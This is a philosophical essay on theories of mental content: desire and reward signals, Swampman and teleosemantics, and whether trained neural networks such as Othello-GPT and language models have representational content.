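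If an animal passes the devaluation test, the value of an outcome affects what it does. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for a desire. On motivational theories, to want something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. Galen Strawson objected with an imaginary species, the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and unable to act. They care a great deal about the weather and are delighted when the sun comes out. They seem to want sunshine, although they are not disposed to do anything about it.

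Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) explains desire in terms of reward. On his theory, someone wants an outcome if representing that outcome as real contributes to a reward signal, which he identifies by its role in a certain kind of learning. In humans and similar animals, he thinks, the signal is a release of dopamine. The theory resembles Dretske's, on which a desire makes its object reinforcing, but Schroeder's ties desire to a particular mechanism in the brain. The Weather Watchers can want sunshine if the sight of it produces the signal.

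The evidence for the mechanism is impressive. As Haas recounts, researchers in the 1990s found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows the error δ in temporal-difference learning. Schroeder's theory requires only that representing the outcome *contribute* to this signal, so an animal can want an outcome that produces no error. For example, a rat that fully expects a pellet worth 20 gets an error of 20 − 20 = 0 when the pellet arrives, though it surely wanted the pellet. Representing the pellet still contributes 20 to the signal, which the expectation cancels.

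*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) makes the identification harder to defend. The experimenters presented rats with pairs of cues, A followed by B and C followed by D, before any cue was associated with food. At first every cue raised dopamine release, but the response to B and D, which the rats could predict, then fell faster. When they reversed the order of the cues, the response to B and D returned at once. The rats had no apparent reason to want B, yet B affected dopamine as an unexpected reward would. Schroeder could say that only one component of the dopamine signal is about reward, but he would then need to identify that component without relying on what the animal wants.

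The theories also have different implications for the rat that has been ill but hasn't yet tasted the sugar again. It still works for the sugar, so on a motivational theory it still wants it. But the taste would now repel it, which suggests that on Schroeder's theory it doesn't. Butlin has used incentive learning to argue that hunger is a drive and not a desire. On a view of this kind, the rat's desire is the value that goal-directed control assigns to sugar, and drives and illnesses change that value only through experience. This seems the more natural description. If a bad curry had made Maya ill but she hadn't realised it was the cause, she might order another, gag on the first mouthful and say that she had wanted it until then. But Schroeder could reply that the *thought* of curry still contributed to her reward signal until that mouthful, so the case doesn't refute him.

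Some Bayesian theories of the brain try to explain behaviour without separate desires. They hold that animals perceive and act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what happens. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that such theories leave important features of behaviour unexplained. They point out that theories across the cognitive sciences use different kinds of representation for what is probable and what is valuable.

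Calling a state valuable doesn't yet give it the right direction of fit. The model-free rat's 10 might be a description of what pressing is worth or an instruction to press. Butlin raised this problem in a 2021 paper on directive content, which directs a consumer's actions rather than describing how things are. The difference affects what counts as a mistake once the pellets have spoiled. If the 10 is a description, it is now false, whereas if it is an instruction, it is a bad one that the rat carries out perfectly by pressing.

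A teleosemanticist can interpret the state by its function. While the rat compares a value of 10 for pressing the lever with 4 for pulling a chain, the values are like descriptions, because they serve their function only if they match what the actions will yield. Once the rat has selected pressing, the state that drives its paw is like an instruction, because its function is to get the lever pressed. On this account, neither state is a desire for food, because nothing in either has the function of bringing about food in particular. The model-based rat comes closer to having such a desire, since it represents pellets, and the value it gives them leads it to do whatever will produce them.

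### What the animals' states are about

These experiments can narrow down the content of a desire. Chocolate and vanilla versions of the same drink provide much the same nourishment, but briefly trained mice that were full of one would still work for the other, so they didn't simply want calories. Maya's refusal of a tasteless drink with the nutrients of curry would be the same kind of evidence. But, as with brain stimulation, the method works only for features that the experimenter can separate. A mouse that wants the chocolate drink and a mouse that wants the taste of chocolate would behave alike in every test that Manusky and colleagues ran.

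The content of the belief is harder to establish. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) describes two kinds of association that could produce goal-directed behaviour. In one, thinking of an outcome prompts the action that has produced it before. In the other, thinking of an action brings its outcome to mind. A rat with the first kind might press a lever because seeing it makes the rat think of sugar. It would press less once sugar no longer appealed to it, and so pass the devaluation test, even though nothing in its link from sugar to pressing seems to represent that pressing *causes* sugar. Papineau could say that the link carries that information anyway, like the fish's disposition to get food. Heyes and Dickinson require an instrumental belief with causal content, and devaluation alone doesn't show that the rat has one.

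Experiments that break the link between pressing and food are useful because they can show that a rat tracks more than how often food follows a press. They test whether it responds to ΔP, the probability of food when it presses minus the probability when it doesn't. But ΔP would also be positive if something else caused both the pressing and the food. To show that a rat distinguishes causing food from merely pressing when food is likely, an experimenter would have to vary the two independently.

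In every extinction test the lever is disconnected, so if a rat presses because it believes that pressing will bring food, its belief is false. Causal theorists, Dretske, and Papineau would explain this misrepresentation differently, but they can all assign the belief the same content and predict the same number of presses.

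## Whether content depends on a state's history

Experiments on rats can't show whether a state's content depends on its history, because every rat has a history. Philosophers have therefore imagined a creature with no history. In 1987 Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. Nobody can tell the copy, Swampman, from Davidson. It leaves the swamp, seems to greet his friends, and moves into his house, where it seems to go on writing philosophy.

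Davidson thought that Swampman would have no thoughts and would mean nothing by its words. It couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, for instance, because it had never met them. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) compares this with a case she published in 1984, in which randomly moving molecules happen to form your exact double. Davidson was concerned with the copy's lack of a personal past, whereas Millikan was more concerned with its lack of an evolutionary one.

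Suppose that lightning replaces Maya in this way just as she sets off for the kitchen. Her copy walks to the fridge and opens it. Neither evolution nor learning selected any part of the copy for anything, so none of its parts has a selected function. A theory that bases content on such functions implies that the copy doesn't want curry or believe that there is any in the fridge. It also implies that the copy hasn't made a mistake if the fridge is empty.

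This result goes further than Putnam's. The two Oscars had the same internal pathways but lived among different liquids, whereas Maya's copy stands in Maya's own kitchen, where things affect it just as they would affect her. If it still has no beliefs, then present pathways don't determine content, even when we include those that run through the surroundings. Causal theorists would disagree about the case. Fodor's conditions concern laws that hold at a single time, so the copy could apparently meet them immediately, but Rupert's theory counts actual encounters, and the copy has had none.

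Teleosemanticists can accept that the copy has much in common with Maya. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same chemical activity occurs in both brains, and that the copy has whatever narrow content the original has. On the teleosemantic view, the copy lacks only states that are true or false in the usual way. A copy that a machine made from Maya would be a different case, because its structure would come from hers, as copied network weights come from the original network.

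### Is the intuition mistaken?

Neander and Millikan hold that Swampman would have no beliefs, though most people think he would. Neander explains the error by noting that in nature, anything as intricately organised as an eye is a product of selection, so it is usually safe to infer a function from an appearance of design. This inference fails only in far-fetched cases like Swampman, where we go on to make the same mistake about content. Neander and Millikan compare this to supposing that there could be water without H2O, which was natural in 1700 but mistaken. They hold that Swampman may likewise be possible, but that he could not have beliefs.

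The comparison shows how the intuition could be wrong, but not that it is. For that, Millikan offers an argument about scientific kinds. She calls a group a real kind if there is a good reason why we can learn about some members by studying others. We can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection removes many harmful variations. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, but because they have the same physical constitution. We could learn from studying Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which we couldn't learn from studying other people. Millikan argues that no real kind narrower than *physical object* includes both Swampman and the rest of us, so human psychology doesn't cover him.

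Millikan denies that we can generalise from humans to Swampman. Humans usually salivate, so Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too, but she argues that this conclusion follows by logic from two separate facts and that nothing connects Swampman with humans in general. She is probably right that Swampman isn't human. But if octopuses can have beliefs, belief isn't a specifically human kind, and Swampman may share what makes a creature a believer.

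She also argues that present dispositions can't settle what anyone's thoughts refer to. Swampman might see Davidson's sister-in-law in the garden and take her for Davidson's wife, so his actual responses are an unreliable guide. We would have to consider how he would respond in other situations, and then decide which situations count. He wouldn't recognise the wife in a good enough disguise. He would respond to a lookalike from Australia as he does to the wife, and to a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland as he does to a real one. Excluding these situations as abnormal would require a standard of normality, and Swampman has no past and belongs to no population that could set one.

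This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on present dispositions, and causal theorists faced a version of it in the case of dogs seen at dusk. But it doesn't show that history solves the problem, since the frog's long history was compatible with several contents. It also doesn't show that Swampman's states have no content. Perhaps he can't think about a particular woman he has never met, but it is harder to believe that he can't notice that the water he is standing in is wet.

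### Does the theory concern only the actual world?

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson objected in 1997 that teleosemantics doesn't fit what we care about. Papineau discusses a version of their example in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*. In it, future surgeons restore lost beliefs by replacing damaged parts of the brain with silicon implants. One night, loose molecules in the laboratory happen to form a perfect replica of an implant, and a surgeon uses it by accident. The patient recovers completely, and it would be absurd for the patient to complain that the implant has no history of selection.

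A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked Papineau whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first thought he could say no because they might be conscious. But most people think cows are conscious and still find it acceptable to kill them painlessly. Killing a person seems worse because people make plans and form relationships, and on Papineau's theory Swamppeople can do neither.

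In this 2001 paper, Papineau answers that he doesn't need to reject our intuitions about such cases. Teleosemantics claims only that, in the actual world, the states that play the roles of belief and desire have a history of selection. Someone dying of thirst in an imaginary desert would drink from a pool of XYZ, but this is no evidence that water isn't H2O. Papineau could therefore allow that an imaginary Swampman would have beliefs. He accepts that the theory would be false if there were plenty of real Swampmen.

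Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that actual organisms raise the same problem. One example might be the first animal with a useful mutation, before selection has favoured the mutation. Millikan could reply that a new trait sometimes derives a function from the mechanism that produced it, so such cases may not be decisive.

Schulte's objection is more damaging. Being composed of H2O is what makes something water, because it explains the features by which we recognise water. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain how beliefs work now in the way that H2O explains water's features, since Swampman's states work just as ours do without such a history. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson wrote in 2002 that Papineau's position differed little from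 a functionalism on which "belief" refers to whatever plays a certain causal role.

These objections seem right about the 2001 position. If a creature without a history could have beliefs, then having a belief doesn't consist in having a certain history. Papineau still thinks history is worth knowing. If someone uses an old bicycle as a spinning wheel, for example, knowing that it was built as a bicycle helps us understand its quirks. But he grants that if we already knew all its causal powers, we would learn nothing more about them from its history. On this comparison, a state's history is useful evidence about the state but needn't be part of what gives it content.

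In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022), Papineau changes his mind and holds that Swampman definitely wouldn't represent anything. His new answer to Schulte is that the essence of a kind has to explain why its typical features occur together across its members, not how each member works. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, the ability to swoop and large mouths or beaks, because similar selection pressures shaped them. Representational systems also share features. They typically recognise a thing from many angles, build complex representations out of simpler ones, such as those of edges, and adjust through conditioning. Because these systems evolved separately many times, Papineau explains their similarities by selection for fitting behaviour to circumstances rather than by common ancestry, and concludes that such selection is the essence of representation.

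Papineau's account meets Schulte's demand for an explanation, but it oddly implies that a chance duplicate of a swallow wouldn't be an aerial insectivore, even though it would chase flies and live on them. That looks more like a decision about how to classify animals than a discovery about them. An opponent can agree that selection explains why so many representational systems are alike, but hold that it causes representation without being part of what representation is. Papineau himself says that an analysis of representation that leaves out history can be perfectly productive.

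Schulte suggests that teleosemanticists should appeal instead to our ordinary idea that a true belief meets a standard and a false one falls short. Selection would then explain something that causal roles leave out. Papineau replies that non-historical theories also distinguish true beliefs from false ones, so they can account for this modest standard. If he is right, the need to allow for error doesn't by itself show that content depends on the past.

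### Content that comes with learning

Shea's theory allows Swampman to have content while still making content depend on history. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea's view is that Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he acts and learns from feedback. Shea doesn't claim that his theory covers beliefs, but we can apply the idea to Maya's copy. Suppose the copy finds curry in the fridge, eats it and so becomes more likely to go there when next hungry. Learning has now begun to stabilise the outcome, and the states that produced the trip can begin to have content.

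This makes the result easier to accept, but it puts the boundary in an odd place, between the copy's first and second trips. Both trips might involve almost the same brain activity, and both might succeed because there was curry in the fridge, but only the second could succeed because the copy represented the fridge correctly. Shea can answer that on the first trip nothing yet made finding curry a success rather than something that just happened. That answer is consistent, but anyone watching would say the copy was looking for food both times.

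The copy's states would also acquire content at different times. Those that guide its hand might do so within minutes, but the state that corresponds to Maya's belief that Lima is the capital of Peru might not affect any rewarded action for years. A defender could say that this state gets its content sooner, from concepts the copy uses in other thoughts, but would then need a theory of how those concepts combine.

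### Functions without a past

Papineau also gives a good argument for leaving history out of an account of content. If we ascribe a truth condition to the frog's visual state, we can tell when its strike will catch an insect, as well as when it will strike. We can discover both patterns by studying frogs alive today. Some philosophers therefore still hold that content depends on function but define functions without referring to past selection.

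On Nanay's modal theory, roughly, a trait has the function of doing X if doing X *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping would help its owner. Nanay applies this to the pragmatic representations that guide actions directly:

R represents that p if and only if R's carrying the information that p would contribute to the organism's fitness.

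When Maya picks up a cup, she needs to represent its location, size and weight. Her copy would also do better with accurate information about the cup, so it could have such representations as soon as it came into existence.

Artiga argued in 2014 that Nanay's theory isn't really about functions. The rough definition does seem too broad. It would help Maya if her ears could detect poison, but detecting poison isn't a function of ears. To exclude such cases, Nanay has to limit which possibilities count. Hundertmark reports in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) that, on Nanay's view, whether it is correct to ascribe a function depends partly on our explanatory interests. Interests already have content, so a reduction of content can't rely on them.

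Garson objected in 2019 that all theories of function involve history. Nanay's theory may illustrate this, because it appeals to inclusive fitness. Hundertmark notes that inclusive fitness takes account of an organism's relatives, and who counts as a relative depends on descent.

Hundertmark also presents a dilemma for theories of this kind. They require the systems that make or use representations to have certain dispositions, such as a disposition to improve fitness when a representation carries the right information. If an organism's actual body and surroundings affect whether it has the disposition, content is too easy to lose. On Nanay's theory, an animal in a sheltered breeding programme where nothing it does affects its fitness would have no pragmatic representations. It therefore couldn't act, because Nanay uses these representations to distinguish actions from mere movements. The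 same dilemma affects Timothy Schroeder's proposal that functions come from regulation, as when the body regulates its temperature. On that view, a visual state has content only if some system would correct it when it failed to match the world. Nothing would correct it in complete darkness, yet people can still hallucinate and have visual images there.

The natural reply is that darkness and captivity only prevent the disposition from showing itself. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve under standard conditions. This reply requires an account of which conditions are standard for a brain. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is those in which the rest of the body and the environment are as the system was designed to have them. In biology this means design by selection, so content would again depend on history. Someone might define standard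 conditions another way, but the definition would have to work for a creature with no ancestors and no peers.

Gualtiero Piccinini relies less on history but doesn't eliminate it. He defines a function as a regular contribution to an organism's biological goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A sensory state represents that p if the system producing it has the function of making it carry the information that p, and the state can guide behaviour with respect to p. Because the contribution has to be regular across a population, one animal's injury doesn't remove the function. But the relevant population may extend into the past, and it is unclear which population Swampman belongs to. He can share human functions and have content immediately if resembling humans is enough for membership, but not if membership requires descent. Hundertmark doubts that a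 theory based on types of trait can avoid the Swampman problem.

### Experience without content

Many philosophers think that a person's experience at any moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. If so, Maya's copy has experiences as soon as it exists. When it looks at a tomato, it has the same sensation of red that Maya would. It then presumably seems to the copy that something is red, and this seeming is a state with content. Some of the copy's states would therefore have content even though the copy has no history.

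Dretske avoids this conclusion by denying that experience depends only on the present state of the body, so the copy could lack both content and experience. This fits his view that content depends on learning or evolution, but it implies that a creature could burn its hand, scream and pull away exactly as Maya would, and feel nothing. Neander and Papineau allow that the copy has experiences but deny that these must have content. The copy could have the same experience Maya has when she sees red, without being right or wrong about the tomato.

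Their position is consistent, and less alarming than Dretske's, but defenders of phenomenal intentionality, such as Kriegel and Mendelovici, would reject it. Papineau can reply that experience and content seem inseparable because they always occur together in ordinary people, who all have a past.

A teleosemanticist could also concede that sensations have some content without a history and still hold that beliefs need one. The copy might then see something brown in a plastic box without being able to believe that it is curry. This would preserve the historical account of belief, but a reduction would have to explain the content of sensations in some other way.

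## Whether the internal states of trained networks have content

An artificial neural network did not evolve by natural selection, but unlike Swampman it has a history that explains why it works as it does, because training repeatedly adjusted it to improve its outputs. If functions can come from learning as well as from evolution, a network's internal states may have functions, and so perhaps content. It is harder to say what those functions are, especially when the network was trained only on text.

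### How training changes a network

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer combines these into a new list until the last layer gives an output. The network's weights, which start out random, determine how much each number contributes to the next list. A large language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token.

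Such models usually learn by predicting the next word of existing text, as Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Peru is Lima", and the network, shown everything but the last word, gives "Lima" a probability of 0.25. The usual measure of error is

loss = −ln P(the token that came next),

which is 1.39 here and would fall to 0.69 if the probability rose to 0.5. The training algorithm works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, w, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

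w ← w − η ∂loss/∂w.

Here η sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

This differs from natural selection in some ways. There is no population of rival networks, and the algorithm responds to the effects a small change in a weight would have, whereas functions on Neander's account depend on the effects earlier items actually had. But these differences may not matter much, because once a weight has a value, training keeps or changes it according to its effects on the network's outputs. Reward strengthened a connection in Dretske's bird in a similar way. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) finds it unclear whether training involves selection in the strict sense, but points out that on some leading theories, including Shea's, learning is enough.

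Dretske's own account applies less easily to trained networks. The bird already had an indicator that learning could recruit, but a network with random weights may not have one, in which case training has to build the indicator and its effects together.

### What the feedback rewards

In next-token prediction, the standard of success is the token that actually comes next in the text. In supervised learning, people label examples, such as photographs of dogs and foxes, and training moves the network's outputs towards the labels. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output or takes an action and receives a score, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing.

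These standards can differ from what the developers wanted. Suppose people labelling photographs mistake foxes in poor light for dogs. Training then pushes the network to call those foxes dogs, because classifying them correctly would increase the loss. Its function seems to be to match the labels. We could say its real function is to recognise dogs, because its developers built it for that, but this function would come from their intentions, which already have content. Dretske's appeal to a teacher had the same problem.

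A score for winning a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. Reinforcement learning can therefore tie a network's functions more directly to outcomes, but only if the score measures the right outcome.

### Copied weights

Companies run many copies of a model, and usually only the original weights went through training. On Neander's and Millikan's theories, the copied weights can still have functions, since a copied weight has its value because that value lowered the loss in the original network. Engineers often round the weights to save memory, but this needn't remove their functions, just as a slight mutation doesn't stop a heart from having the function of pumping blood.

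Copies of a trained network are more awkward for Dretske, who held that content explains an individual's behaviour only if it comes from that individual's own learning. The copy gives the same answers as the original for the same mechanical reasons, but Dretske would apparently have to say that content explains only the original's answers.

If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained network, it would create a network version of Swampman. On a historical theory, then, we can't tell whether a network has content by inspecting its weights alone.

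### Finding a game board inside a network

The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as C5 or E6, not the rules or the layout of the board.

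After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. The experimenters also trained a version on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and so about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games with that opening, which it can't have memorised, was 0.02 per cent.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Their best probe misclassified squares, which could be empty, black or white, only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

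This shows that someone can read the board from the activations, but not that the network uses this information. So the experimenters altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the changed board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. The alteration worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, cutting the errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

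In a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler code. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, was about 75 per cent accurate at labelling discs black or white, but 99.6 per cent accurate at labelling them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The researchers could also change the network's predictions by adding a single vector to its activations at each layer, in effect pushing them towards *mine*, which left only 0.10 errors on average.

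The result helps to narrow down the content of the network's states. A more powerful probe can also recover black and white, because ownership and whose turn it is together determine colour. What a probe can recover therefore depends partly on how much calculation the probe does itself. Adding the direction for *mine* changes the network's behaviour, which suggests that its later layers use ownership.

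The encoded board doesn't fully explain the network's success. From about the middle of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in a layer before the first one from which they could decode the whole board. The network may use shortcuts when few squares are empty. But altering the encoded board still changed the network's predictions late in the game.

Later studies suggest that this result holds for other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer version. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues added pictures of the board to the training data, which improved the network's predictions and made its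 internal representations more robust to irrelevant changes.

### What the direction for a square means

In state M, the network's activations point in the direction for *E6 is mine*. No physical disc on E6 ever caused M, because a computer generated the training games as lists of moves. The board is an abstract position that the moves determine, and the theories disagree about whether M can represent that position.

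| Theory | What decides the content of M | Likely content |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Which causal link the others depend on | Some pattern of moves |
| Neander | What the earlier layers respond to | Some pattern of moves |
| Dretske | What M indicated when training gave it its effects | Either E6 is mine, or the moves that made it so |
| Millikan | What M had to match for the later layers to succeed | E6 is mine |
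| Shea | Which correlation most directly explains success | E6 is mine |
| Egan | What is convenient for researchers | Either |

On Fodor's theory, the moves are related to the board as light on the retina is related to a dog. If someone renamed the squares, the same positions would no longer produce M in the same way, but the old lists of names would still produce it. Neander could try to argue that the network responds to the position *by* responding to the moves, but her theory requires what is represented to be a cause, and it is doubtful that an abstract position causes anything.

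Millikan and Shea have a good reason to say that M represents the board rather than the moves that led to it. Many different sequences of moves leave the same player holding E6, and they affect which moves are legal next only through the position they produce. The later layers can produce legal moves if M matches who holds E6, however the disc got there. When an experimenter adds M although the opponent holds E6, M is false, and the network's predictions are wrong for the actual game.

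Someone could still insist that M means *the moves so far were of a kind that leaves E6 mine*, which, given the rules, is true in exactly the games where E6 is mine. The unreachable boards count somewhat against this reading, because the network's predictions fit them even though no sequence of moves leads to them. But the later layers may use the state for each square without checking whether any game could produce them all together. The experiments therefore favour the reading on which M is about the board, but they don't rule out the one on which it is about the moves.

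In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) uses the Othello results to argue that language models have representations and are not just look-up tables that pair stored inputs with outputs. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman presents these conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only text.

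Yetman's other main example is a 2022 study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 pairs of colour names and numerical colour codes, then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They then shifted all the pairings systematically, which kept the relations between colours the same but made the new pairings unlikely to be in the model's training data. The model scored 36 per cent on these, against 13 per cent when the pairings were random, a difference that a table of memorised pairs couldn't explain.

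Unlike Shea, Yetman doesn't tie representation to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map of Toronto. The map, however, got its content from the mapmaker, and nobody intended M to stand for anything. Shea appeals to success partly to choose among the many conditions a state correlates with. Yetman's conditions give strong reason to think that M represents something, but they don't settle whether it represents the board or the moves.

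### Words or the world?

Othello moves and Othello boards belong to the same small, rule-governed domain, but a language model that predicts the word "curry" has had no contact with curry. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which and eventually starts answering one person in place of the other. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut, and nothing in its head seems to be about coconuts.

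Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of whether a network's activations can be about things outside language. In the published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they argue that language models can meet two conditions from teleosemantics. The first is that a state carries information about something in the world, and the second is that a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

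Language models rely on the people who wrote their training text to meet the first condition. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because of what others have said or written. A language model is one more link in that chain of communication. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out, this view requires denying that a system needs direct causal contact with what it represents.

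Adding senses wouldn't be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its states would be rich in sensory detail, but its training would still only reward it for predicting recordings.

The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a later stage of training gives a language model the function of producing true statements, so that a false statement is a failure by a standard that concerns the world. In this stage, people rank the model's answers by standards such as honesty and harmlessness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further changes to the language model's weights.

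But the facts affect the weights indirectly, through the rater's beliefs, the ranking and then the reward model's scores. If raters share a mistaken belief, training rewards the model for repeating it. The model's function might therefore be to produce what raters approve of, since approval explains the changes to its weights more directly than truth does. A defender could reply that raters approved of the answers so often only because the answers were usually true. The same reasoning supports the claim that flies, and not only dark specks, explain why frogs still snap.

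Schüle raises a different doubt, holding that this later training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were. If so, the states that carry information about uranium or Peru already existed before this training because they helped to predict text. They could still gain a new function, as feathers that first kept animals warm could later survive because they helped with flight. But this requires that the later training would have changed the states if they had led to false answers. If it would have left them alone anyway, they didn't survive because they led to true answers.

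Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that a language model's only connection to the world is borrowed from human raters. In Cojocariu's view, teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to feed and flee, and it is unconvincing when the standard is linguistic. Borrowing does not seem to rule out content, since a pupil who learns about uranium from a teacher borrows too. But the pupil also has many thoughts about things she has seen and handled, and it is unclear whether a system could borrow all its content.

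In a blog post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that complete dependence on other people's words is a substantial difference between language models and animals. They point to newer models that control robots and are trained on a combination of images, language, bodily states and actions. Some states of such a model may survive training because they help it to change the world in a certain way, which is much closer to the frog's case. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that even if a network's states have content, it may not match human concepts.

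### When a map inside the network is more than a coincidence

Relations among a model's states often match relations in the world. Words for similar colours produce similar activations, and prompts about historical events produce activations ordered by the events' dates. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) agrees with Shea that such a match counts as representation only if the system is causally sensitive to the internal relation and the match helps explain the system's success.

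Williams describes experiments by Jack Merullo and colleagues that provide some evidence of causal sensitivity. The models had to name a country's capital. At certain layers they added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", and adding the same vector in other contexts could turn "China" into "Beijing" or "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so it can't be the whole mechanism.

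Whether the match explains success depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks training history settles which task it has. Training on text alone selects continuations for being probable, whereas training on human rankings also selects answers for being true or appropriate.

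A model whose only task is to predict text might still represent the world in order to predict well, just as someone guessing tomorrow's weather headlines might do best by tracking the weather. But the model might instead rely on which words tend to occur together. Williams proposes testing this with cases where the facts and the word patterns differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with the name of its capital, "Canberra". Researchers would adjust a model's states to match either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and see which change improved its performance more.

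In a 2023 study, Yida Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations away from a city's true location, and the model became worse at saying which country the city was in. But as Williams notes, Chen and colleagues didn't compare this with the effect of changing how well the activations matched word patterns, and they scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had trained only on text. The study shows that the spatial states affect the answers, but leaves open whether those states are about places or place names.

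### Does this explain how representation begins?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sees a more basic problem. Wu distinguishes statistical encodings, which capture regularities in data, from what Wu calls content-manipulable representations. A content-manipulable representation stands for something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it stands for, and the system can get things wrong by its own standard. Language models certainly have statistical encodings. Wu argues that we can't tell whether they have also developed content-manipulable representations, because every major theory of mind assumes a system that is already organised to represent. Dretske's theory, for example, assumes that the learner already has a suitable causal and functional architecture.

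This objection to Dretske seems too strong. His bird needs eyes, muscles and connections that reward can strengthen, but none of these has content before the bird learns, so Dretske assumes only a mechanism that *could* come to represent. Wu is right, though, that if we have shown only that a state has the right effects, calling it sensitive to content takes for granted what a reduction has to explain. Wu's third requirement is also demanding. If a system must itself register its errors as errors, a frog that keeps snapping at pellets may not represent anything either.

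### Networks that resemble one another

Some researchers hope to avoid these questions by comparing networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which models' internal representations become more alike as the models get larger and better, because they all approximate the structure of one reality. Their evidence comes from kernel alignment, a measure of whether pairs of inputs that produce similar states in one network also produce similar states in another.

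Landau and Keren object that such agreement doesn't fix what any state represents. For example, suppose that in two networks the states for dogs and foxes have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the state for curry. The networks agree perfectly. But if we reinterpret the dog state as standing for foxes and the fox state as standing for dogs, every similarity stays the same. With more inputs, the pattern would usually be less symmetrical and would rule out this swap, but something else would still have to connect the pattern to dogs, as with functionalism.

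The agreement may also be weaker than it looked. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 paper in which Fabian Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models have more opportunities for spurious correlation, so they can seem more alike by chance. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some similarities at a more local level remained.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) moves a state from one network into another to see whether it has the same effects there. This would be more informative than a similarity score, because a successful transfer would show that the second network can use the state. But networks that learned from much the same text might share states for tracking words just as easily as states for tracking the world.

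## Whether artificial agents have beliefs that work together with desires

A neural network could represent an Othello board or the capital of Peru without wanting anything. To have beliefs and desires that work together as a person's do, an artificial system would also need states that set its goals, and those states would have to combine with its representations to produce its behaviour.

### Agents and classifiers

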